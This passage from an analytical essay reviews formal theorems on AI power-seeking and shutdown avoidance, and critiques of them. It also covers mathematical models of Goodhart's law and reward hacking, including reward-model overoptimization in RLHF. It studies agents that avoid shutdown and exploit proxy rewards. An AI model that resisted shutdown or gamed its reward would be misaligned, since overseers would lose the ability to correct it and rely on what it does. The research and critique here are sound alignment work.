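A small change breaks the symmetry. The robot now has to pass through a state called Setup, where it can't stay, before it can play either game for ever. Shutdown still takes one step, and every other state where the robot can stay is farther away. Let γ be 0.5, so that playing is worth, per step, the average of Setup's reward and the better game's reward. Let the four rewards be 0, 7, 9 and 10. If Off has 9, Setup 10 and the games 7 and 0, playing is worth 8.5, so the robot accepts shutdown. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, 14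 favour shutdown and 10 favour playing.

If the same robot maximises only its long-run average reward, what happens in Setup no longer matters, and playing is optimal under 16 of the 24 assignments. The paper's broadest results are for agents of this kind. Turner and colleagues proved that their optimal policies tend not to settle in any particular state when they could stay in others instead. An agent can pass through most states without settling there, but it can't leave a shutdown state, so for most reward functions the optimal policy never enters it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who is next to a ghost can die at once or survive and reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them are very different from the game's score.

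The definition of POWER does not make these theorems true automatically, as an example in the paper shows. An agent chooses between two roads. The first leads to a place from which it can reach any of three final states, and the second leads more directly to two of those three. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER at the end of the first road is 3/4 and at the end of the second it is 2/3. Yet the first road is optimal only a third of the time, when the best final state is the one that only it can reach. Otherwise the second road gets the agent to the best state sooner. Seeking POWER and acting optimally go together when the roads lead to separate sets of final states, one of which contains a copy of the other.

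The 2021 theorems therefore support part of the original list. They give conditions under which staying on and keeping options open are optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. In his 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner claims to have proved "reasonably broad conditions" for instrumental convergence, but only predicts that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world.

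### Agents that don't maximize

Real systems rarely find optimal policies. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) looked for the property of optimal agents that the pairing argument depends on, and found that it is enough for someone to be able to redirect the agent by changing its settings.

In the theorem, a decision procedure is a function that takes some parameters, such as a list of rewards, and returns the probability of each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if some fixed swap turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. A procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable, because no setting makes it favour B. If there are n such swaps, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. This gives a stronger version of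 the earlier result. For the chess robot, A is Off and B contains the two games, so n is 2 and at least twice as many orderings favour staying on as favour Off.

The theorem covers several kinds of agent, as long as B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the whole set of choices unchanged:

- agents that choose the best outcome, or the worst
- agents that choose better outcomes with exponentially higher probability, known as Boltzmann-rational agents
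- agents that draw a few outcomes at random and take the best of them
- satisficers, which choose at random among outcomes that are good enough
- quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of outcomes

More generally, it covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utility of the available outcomes.

An agent that minimises reward also stays on in four of the six orderings, because the lowest reward is in one of the two games as often as the highest. The result for satisficers is weaker than it may sound. Suppose the chess robot accepts any reward of at least 3. If Off has the reward 0, the robot always stays on. In the other four orderings, Off and one of the games are both good enough, so the robot is as likely to shut down as to stay on. This satisfies the theorem because no ordering favours shutdown, even though only two of the six favour staying on.

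What the agent is choosing between also matters. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* starts with a choice of five actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If reward depends only on the action itself, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the four fatal actions as favour climbing down. If reward depends on what is on the screen a thousand steps later, climbing down gives access to far more outcomes, so most reward functions favour survival. The tendency to survive therefore depends on the agent choosing actions for their later consequences.

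Turner and Tadepalli argued that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable in this second sense. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to learn to leave the first room of the game, so no change in the rewards can send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms may stay in the first room for the key, but it will fetch a sword if someone swaps the rewards for keys and swords. Turner and Tadepalli proved results for simplified versions of such cases. They also suggested, explicitly as speculation, that reward settings would give advanced systems different internal goals and that most settings would lead them to seek power in the real world.

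### Goals that survive training

Training rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest, so it doesn't pick a goal at random from all possible goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether, after training had ruled out many goals, most of the remaining ones would still favour avoiding shutdown. They defined the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with that training. When other researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

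Suppose a trained agent enters a new situation where it can either shut down or do something else, and can't return to any state it saw in training. The rewards of the new states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so swapping those rewards turns one compatible goal into another. This lets Krakovna and Kramar apply the 2022 theorem within the smaller set of goals.

In their version of shutdown, unlike the chess robot's, the agent collects the reward for being off only once. Suppose this reward is 10, γ is 0.9, and the agent could instead enter a room and stay there with a reward of 0.5 per step. Counting from the next step, staying is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, staying is worth 100 and shutting down 0.5, so the agent stays. Such a swap works for any state to which the agent can keep returning, if the discounted number of visits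 is more than 1. For a room that the agent first reaches on its third step and then never leaves, γ must be above about 0.62.

If n states meet this condition, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With ten such rooms, the figure is about 91%. A more patient agent can use more distant rooms, so n rises with γ.

Krakovna and Kramar listed their assumptions and hoped that others would relax them. The agent must learn a goal, and that goal must be a random draw from the compatible set. There must be finitely many states and actions, γ must be high, and the new situation must be completely cut off from the training states. Rewards also can't be negative, because an agent that received a negative reward at every step while running might prefer to be off. The random draw probably matters most for the prediction, because real training may produce some compatible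 goals more often than others. A proof that most compatible goals favour staying on therefore doesn't show that training is likely to produce a goal that does.

A more recent paper, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), returns to Bostrom's wording and argues that results with strong assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and environments. It gives its own formal definitions of power and instrumental convergence. Once someone has chosen a distribution of rewards, POWER assigns a number to every state, so any two states can be compared. But the 2025 paper argues that in many situations the available options can't be ranked by any notion of power that agents would generally have reason to seek, and that the thesis then doesn't help predict what an agent will do. The thesis is probably more useful, according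 to the paper, for predicting the behavior of agents that have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

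## Is what was proved what people meant by power-seeking?

Researchers changed each part of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis when they made it exact. They replaced "intelligent agents" with optimal policies, and later with decision procedures that someone can redirect. They replaced "a wide range of goals" with most ways of assigning a set of rewards to states. They defined "power", which neither Omohundro nor Bostrom had emphasized, as POWER, a state's average value to an agent that always acts optimally.

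### Power over whom?

People who worry that AI systems will seek power usually mean power over people. In the abstract of their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues refer instead to "power over the environment", and their model treats any people as part of that environment. The philosopher Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that an agent might seek POWER to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

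In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives an example in which one person's power doesn't reduce anyone else's. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and they are all so meek that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each can bring about any outcome, so each has absolute power in the formal sense. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves it to others to prove when this happens. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is closer to the common worry about power-seeking, because their agent strips resources from regions where people might live.

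A definition can also make the thesis too easy to prove. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends at no cost, then power is useful by definition, just as free birthday candles are. POWER avoids this problem, since an agent sometimes does better by giving it up. Tarsney adds that even elementary results about power can be informative, because they imply that agents will take risks for it. Suppose an agent values its present position at 0.5, a stronger position at 0.8 and a disaster at 0. The agent will gamble on reaching the stronger position if the chance of disaster is below 37.5%.

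### The spherical cow

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected early on that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. In an online discussion with Turner, he asked what the optimal policy for humans would be. It would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproducing, and people who had it would probably be born knowing vast amounts. Knowing that policy doesn't help predict what people actually do.

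Turner compared the objection to complaining that real cows aren't spheres when someone explains how a spherical cow rolls downhill. He thought you should start with the simple model and then ask which differences from reality matter. Ngo replied that some simple models describe a different phenomenon altogether. He said Turner could model the cow only by making it infinitely heavy, so that what looked like rolling was the hill falling into a black hole. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which looks like skill only when the task is very easy.

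Turner's best reply was about which features of optimal behaviour carry over to real agents. A very convoluted series of actions that would make an agent all-powerful would be optimal for most goals, but nobody should expect a real machine to find it. Turner argued that avoiding shutdown is different because even people can see that it serves most goals better than being switched off, so a more intelligent machine should see it too. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a claim about what real agents can work out, which the theorem doesn't supply. Ngo also doubted that training on a reward function gives an agent a goal of that kind, since it might produce agents that follow rules and don't plan for outcomes.

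Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening had been a serious error. He still found the theorems interesting, but as results about the goals an agent represents internally and plans with.

Turner came to think that both papers had misunderstood reward, the 2021 paper much more than the 2022 paper he wrote with Tadepalli. During training, the reward determines how strongly each experience changes a neural network. The trained network need not have reward as its goal, so a theorem about policies that maximize reward may not describe it. Turner remained proud of the 2021 paper but considered its focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment. He thought the 2022 paper had a better chance of applying to realistic agents.

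In a later essay he was harsher, writing that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on proving power-seeking theorems. He joked that his two papers made him an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. As an example of how counting can fail, the essay describes a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. Almost every function that fits those 992 examples gets most of the other sums wrong, so counting functions suggests that the network should fail on new sums, yet it succeeded. Counting goals may be just as poor a guide to which goals training produces. That doesn't make the theorems false, and it isn't evidence that trained systems will accept shutdown.

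### Which thesis did the paper formalize?

Another critic, who had spent more than 40 hours on the 2021 paper and its earlier versions, argued in a forum discussion that it did not formalize the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom had claimed that several means are convergent, but the critic could find only self-preservation in the paper. The second version had gone further and presented a theorem as showing that far-sighted optimal agents would usually acquire resources, but this had become a conjecture by the June 2021 version.

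The critic also complained that the paper gave no simple description of the environments its main claim covers, and offered a one-way street as a counterexample. Suppose a car can stop at any of five places but can't go back, and the last place is equivalent to shutdown. For a very patient agent with random rewards between 0 and 1, POWER is 5/6 at the first place and 4/5 at the second. But the first place has the highest reward for only a fifth of goals, so the other four fifths favour driving on, which lowers POWER. Turner answered that the theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires the two choices to lead to separate outcomes, and a car that waits at the first place can still reach all the others. He added that stopping before the last place is still optimal for most goals.

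The critic's other example was Pac-Man with a ghost that moves at random. Dying leaves the player in one particular state for certain, and the proof requires a surviving player to have an option that does the same. No such option exists, because the ghost's position is part of the state and a surviving player can't be certain where the ghost will be. The ghost's random movement doesn't make dying more attractive, but it means the theorem no longer covers one of the paper's main illustrations.

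Turner strongly disagreed with nearly everything in the original comment. He pointed to the paper's own caveats and said that he regularly used the theorems to reason about new environments. But he accepted that the conditions needed a clearer explanation. He also agreed that nobody should cite the paper as proving a core alignment argument, though he thought this no longer needed saying. Another participant pointed out that the paper calls power-seeking a "specific instance" of Bostrom's thesis. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it also means that the theorem is narrower than the thesis.

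### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that certain things, such as money or power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. The third, which the argument about catastrophe depends on, is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

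Thorstad says money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow similarly says that becoming a billionaire would be useful but isn't worth the time it would take. Bostrom had treated usefulness as "implying" pursuit, and both philosophers reject that inference. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a related point about degree, that a state that seeks power won't necessarily obliterate all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people in other states.

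In the 2021 theorems, agents with random goals and perfect planning choose to avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks this doesn't answer whether an AI system would try to disempower humanity. The theorems don't show that it would try, but they help explain why people couldn't simply switch it off if it did. If an agent had to disempower humanity to stay on, the theorems would also support the claim that it would try, but whether that is necessary depends on the situation and on what else the agent cares about.

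### Dreamland

Thorstad also objects to the counting used in the theorems. He replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave it. Each state there is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Suppose the chess robot maximizes its long-run average reward. With one Off state and two games, Off has the highest reward in one third of the orderings. If three dream states replace Off, the robot can stay in any of five states, and there are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to them. A dream state has the highest reward in 72 of the 120, or three fifths. Most orderings now favour dreaming, although a dreaming robot can do no more to the outside world than one that is off.

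If such counts predict behaviour, engineers can remove the danger by giving every AI system a large enough Dreamland. Perhaps a sophisticated agent would instead see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but accepting it means giving up the style of argument that made shutdown look unlikely. If having many dream states doesn't make Dreamland more attractive, it isn't clear why having only one Off state should make shutdown less attractive.

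A defender could require interchangeable states to have the same reward, which brings the share back to one third. But somebody has to decide which states are interchangeable, and the same question arises for the games. If chess and checkers count as one outcome, "playing", staying on is best in only half of the orderings. If every final position on the board counts separately, staying on is best in nearly all of them. In David Miller's similar objection about the weather, the ranking of forecasts depended on the choice of words. A running machine does seem able to bring about more kinds of future than one that is off, but this doesn't determine what fraction of goals favour staying on.

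### Swapping an agent's values

Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, and in 18 of them a crime gets the highest value. It doesn't follow that the person was lucky to turn out law-abiding, or that thinking of further crimes would make them more dangerous. Those conclusions depend on how people come to have their values, and the 2021 model contains no training or learning.

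An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), makes a related complaint. The theorems assume almost nothing about designers, so they show at most that designers need to exercise some judgement. Showing that it is difficult to choose a good reward function would take a separate argument.

Thorstad's objection seems right if the theorems are read as predictions. This includes Krakovna and Kramar's theorems, which still assume that a goal is drawn at random after training. The objection doesn't apply to the claim that staying on would be useful for most goals, because that claim doesn't depend on how likely an agent is to have any particular goal.

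### Random desires

Gallow and Tarsney both suppose that an agent's goals are random and ask what instrumental rationality alone would lead it to do. They drop the assumption that goals are sums of rewards over time.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. Longer decisions and larger sets of options produce three biases. Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires in many decisions, and to prefer choices that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and there are five prizes in all. It takes today's prize only if it likes that one best, so it waits four times out of five.

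Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or self-improvement. A preference for more choices can even conflict with survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia that commits to a plan at the start will probably pull the trigger, other things being equal.

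One critic objected that comparing individual plans hides the convergence between them. Suppose Sia has ten plans, each equally likely to be best, and nine of them begin with improving technology. Sia is then no more likely to choose one plan than another, but it improves its technology nine times out of ten. Gallow's bias towards more choices allows for cases like this, so the disagreement is probably about how often real plans share a first step. Gallow replied that critics should dispute how he spreads probabilities over desires, and asked which distribution they would use instead. He mostly confirmed one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.

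Tarsney reaches a more favourable result by comparing the sets of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that different positions make available. If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the other's set in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. A dead agent has only one lottery, which a living agent can presumably also get by doing nothing, so the living agent has at least as much power. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore it. The case for resources is weaker, because it assumes that they help with any goal.

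Tarsney and Gallow disagree about survival mainly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney's argument treats being dead and being alive but idle as leading to the same outcomes. Gallow lets Sia care about the difference, just as an agent calculating digits of π might not want to stop in order to take over the world. If every act leads to its own outcomes, no option contains another. Turner had made a similar concession to Ngo, that instrumental convergence might disappear if goals were drawn uniformly from all preferences over entire histories of the universe. He thought convergence was more likely for goals with the simpler structure of a reward function.

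Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, and the others have 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the rest prefers the first position, because it is sure to be content there and has only a 5/6 chance of that in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position gives more power therefore depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

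The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, because no other position can be better for any goal. In a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

### A narrowed idea

The formal work does only moderately well on the agreed cases. A patient chess robot resists being switched off, as Omohundro said it would, but resource gathering remains a conjecture. The 2021 model can't represent self-improvement, because an optimal agent has nothing to improve. It also can't represent goal protection, because the reward function never changes.

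A reader who saw the formula without the name POWER would probably think it measured opportunity or flexibility. Both fit one ordinary sense of power, being able to do things, but nothing in the formula suggests ruling over anyone.

Tarsney and Gallow, using their own definitions, both find that random goals favour keeping choices open, which matches the 2021 theorems, but they disagree about survival. Tarsney also builds on Turner and colleagues' idea of swapping outcomes, so the agreement between his results and theirs is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

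The informal conclusion holds only under extra conditions. In suitable environments, staying on is optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to states. However, whether trained systems will resist being shut down, or harm people in the process, depends on which goals training produces and what they would lose by resisting.

The best verdict is therefore "narrowed", because the theorems cover only the part of the idea about staying on and keeping options open. "Power" also seems to have two meanings, the ability to achieve one's goals and control over other people, and the formal work is mostly about the first. A reader who takes the 2021 title to be about control over people has mistaken the first meaning for the second.

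The narrowing made several things clearer. Shutdown matters in these models because it is irreversible and leaves only one future. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the argument doesn't need perfect agents. The proofs also showed how much the result depends on how one counts goals, which the phrase "a wide range" had hidden. The short argument about the chess robot holds up well for patient agents whose goals concern the future, so Omohundro's audience could have understood that much in 2008. They didn't have a similar understanding of how many goals count as "most", or of whether gaining options means taking them from other people.

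## Did the formal models of Goodhart's law describe one idea or several?

Researchers formalized Goodhart's law starting from different problems, and their models have less in common than the theorems about power-seeking, most of which extend one another and so share much of their mathematics.

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose that spending has always risen and fallen with the amount of money in bank accounts. If a central bank limits that amount to restrain spending, people may find other ways to pay, and the old relationship ends.

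The better-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace this wording to Keith Hoskin and credit the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. This version is broader than Goodhart's remark because it applies to any measure and leaves out how targeting a measure makes it worse.

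### Four mechanisms

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, listed at least four ways a proxy can fail. He wrote in MIRI's *New paper* (2018) that Goodhart's law is "not a single phenomenon". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) described these ways in more detail in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

- **Regressional:** the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky noise. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone will get tall players, but not the best ones.
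- **Extremal:** very high scores come from conditions unlike those in which people observed the relationship. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings no longer predict damage as they did.
- **Causal:** someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't change the goal. If a teacher raises everyone's grades, nobody has learned more.
- **Adversarial:** other people with their own aims respond to the proxy. In a story that may be a legend, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

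Manheim and Garrabrant admit that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed", because nobody had stated the earlier laws formally. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the regressional type isn't Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but if very tall players are still better on average than merely tall ones, height is no worse a guide at the top than elsewhere, and the relationship hasn't collapsed. The objection depends on whether the law is about missing the best option or about making things worse, and the slogan is unclear on this point.

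### Normal errors

The regressional type has the simplest model. Each option has a true value v and a score m, which is the value plus an error. Suppose values and errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances a and b. The probability density of v, given the score m, is then proportional to

exp(−v²/2a) × exp(−(m − v)²/2b)

The product of the two bell curves is largest where v/a = (m − v)/b, which gives v = m × a/(a + b). The product is also a bell curve, so its peak is its average. The expected value is therefore the score times the value's share of the total variance. If the variances are equal, the expected value is 2 for a score of 4, and 4 for a score of 8.

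The score always overstates the value, but choosing options with higher scores keeps raising the expected value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that if you keep only the highest-scoring options, the correlation between score and value among them, one statistical sign of a good measure, falls very slowly towards zero. They called this a very weak form of Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi later called it "benign", because the measure becomes less informative while the expected value keeps rising.

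Majka and El-Mhamdi also let the value and the error depend on each other. If their covariance is c, the expected value is roughly m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for high scores. The numerator is the covariance between value and score. So when all the distributions are normal, a proxy that correlates positively with the goal stays useful however hard one selects for it.

### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors become extremely rare as they get larger. An error has a heavy tail if the chance that it exceeds x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose half of the options are worth 10 and half are worth 0, and the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. Someone picks at random from the options that score at least a certain amount.

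| Lowest accepted score | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 5 |
| 11 | 9.99 |
| 20 | 8.9 |
| 110 | 5.7 |
| 1,010 | 5.1 |

Selecting for moderately high scores works almost perfectly, but selecting for extremely high scores is hardly better than choosing at random. An error of 1,000 is nearly as likely as one of 1,010, so a huge score is almost no evidence of whether the true value contributed 10 points. If the errors were normally distributed, the expected true value would instead approach 10 as the score increased.

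Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. If the error is independent of the value, is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, the expected value returns to its average over all options as the cut-off rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give rough limits on how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. With a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, selecting fewer than the top 14% may already be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

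These models don't fit the four-part list neatly. A score that is the goal plus independent noise is regressional by definition, although Manheim and Garrabrant assumed normal noise in their model. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in agent foundations, calls regressional failure the easiest to beat because one can correct for the noise with Bayes' rule. If the noise has heavy tails, the option with the highest score may no longer be the best choice after that correction. The result looks extremal even though the relationship between proxy and goal is the same everywhere.

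### Leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied proxies that are accurate but incomplete. A person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. In their example, a content recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers want the sum of the four to be high but tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement quality. Limited resources are represented by a constraint that the squares of the four attributes add up to at most 100.

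Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two attributes at 7 each, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. The system raises revenue and engagement equally by taking resources from the other two. When all four are at 5, the total has risen to 20. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are at zero, so the total falls to about 14.1 even though the proxy has risen throughout.

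Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such optimization converges, every attribute the objective omits ends at its lowest possible level. The loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if endless gains in one attribute can't compensate people for endless losses in another. More precisely, the possible states above any given level of utility must form a closed and bounded set. They also showed that a person can, at least in theory, avoid the loss by changing the objective at intervals.

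Manheim and Garrabrant had noted that a metric may reflect only some of the causes of a goal, and they expected this to add noise or produce extremal failures. Competition for resources is a different mechanism that involves no noise, and none of their four types of Goodhart failure describes it well.

A proxy can also fail by rewarding too much. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the agent gets a large reward for reaching the real goal but must then wait a long time without reward. If the proxy gives even a small reward for a state that is useful only as a means, the agent gets more reward on average by staying in that state forever.

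### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when one can be certain that a proxy is safe. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given set of policies, if the functions rank some pair of those policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, a change of policy that increases the proxy reward can never decrease the true reward.

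One example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one, though it sometimes ranks them as equal.

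That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic if a coin lands heads and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first scores 0.5 on the proxy and the second scores 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this always happens when the policy set includes every small variation on some policy. As in the power-seeking proofs, a policy's value is its visit counts weighted by the rewards, so policies with equal value lie on flat, parallel sheets. If two reward functions have differently angled sheets, they must disagree somewhere, because some small change in policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. The only unhackable pairs are therefore those that rank all policies identically and those in which one reward function gives every policy the same value. The result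 still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem about finite sets of policies is not quite right. They stated that if two of the policies behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But if there are only two policies and the true reward favours one of them, any proxy that distinguishes them either gives the same ranking, and so is equivalent, or reverses it, and so is hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. The paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world.

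The definition doesn't mention optimization, and it doesn't require that the proxy was ever any good. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict". It counts a policy that would solve climate change but score badly at dishwashing as evidence against a dishwashing reward, even though an agent learning to wash dishes would be very unlikely to find that policy. They add that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

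### Improvement followed by decline

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai, Skalse and colleagues (2023) looked for cases where optimizing the proxy first improves the true reward and then reduces it. They again represented each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which reward increases fastest.

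A triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 6) shows how the pattern arises. Let the true reward be x and the proxy be x + y, so that they increase fastest in directions 45° apart. An agent that starts at (0.5, 0.5) and increases the proxy as fast as possible moves diagonally to (2, 2), on the sloping side, and the true reward rises from 0.5 to 2. The agent can still increase the proxy by following that side up to (0, 6), but the true reward then falls to 0. If the proxy were 3x + y, the agent would turn the other way at the sloping side and end at (3, 0), the best point for the true reward.

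The relationship between the two rewards changes when the agent reaches a boundary, so this is closest to the extremal type. Karwowski and colleagues proved that an agent can avoid the decline if it knows an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards and stops once the proxy rises too slowly for the distance moved. In the triangle, the proxy rises by about 1.41 per unit of distance before the wall and 0.45 after it. The threshold for 45° is 1, so the agent stops at the wall, where the rate falls below that threshold.

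Karwowski and colleagues tested many small environments, including grids, trees and random MDPs, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. Of 30,400 results, 19.3% showed the decline. Early stopping always prevented it but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable over the set of all policies, yet about four fifths of these experiments showed no decline.

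### Proxies that worked under ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) sought a definition of reward hacking that applies only to reasonable proxies. Optimizing the exact opposite of the true reward makes things worse, but they wouldn't call that reward hacking, because nobody would choose the opposite as a proxy. They start with a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy must correlate with the true reward across the situations this policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

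In one traffic simulation, the true goal was to reduce total commuting time and the proxy was average speed. Higher average speed normally goes with shorter commutes, but the optimized self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved fast while everyone on the ramps waited. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to −57,380.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. Then

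gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² measures how far the situations and actions that the new policy produces differ from the base policy's. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the same proxy gain guarantees nothing. When they penalized this difference in the traffic simulation, the true reward rose to −1,150, better than under the base policy.

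### What happened with language models?

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy for what people want.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this without asking people to judge every answer. They used one reward model as the "gold standard", trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimized language models against the imitations. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the gold-standard score followed a Goodhart curve, which was less pronounced for larger reward models and for those with more training data. Laidlaw and colleagues ran a similar experiment, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the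 proxy. Unrestricted optimization lowered the true score from 16.37 for the base model to a median of 9.16 over five runs.

Developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. In that experiment, the KL penalty raised the true score to 16.81, and a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. But Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty isn't enough if errors have heavy tails. A model can then add about c to its average score by giving answers that score above t a probability of c/t. As t grows, the KL penalty for this change falls towards zero, and the true quality is no better than before. If errors instead have light tails and are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty improves quality without limit.

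Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, and the scores appeared to have light tails. By their theorem, light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably occurs because the errors do depend on true quality, since whatever leads a reward model to overrate an answer may also make the answer bad.

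Kwa and colleagues give an example of how much this can matter. True values are normal with variance 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all others have no error. A score of 10 almost certainly comes from an option worth at most 1, because a true value of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9. They write that the expected value tends to 0 as the cut-off score rises. It seems to tend to 1 instead, because among the options with errors, one worth 1 needs the smallest error to reach the cut-off. Either way, the expected value stops improving even though the errors average zero and have light tails.

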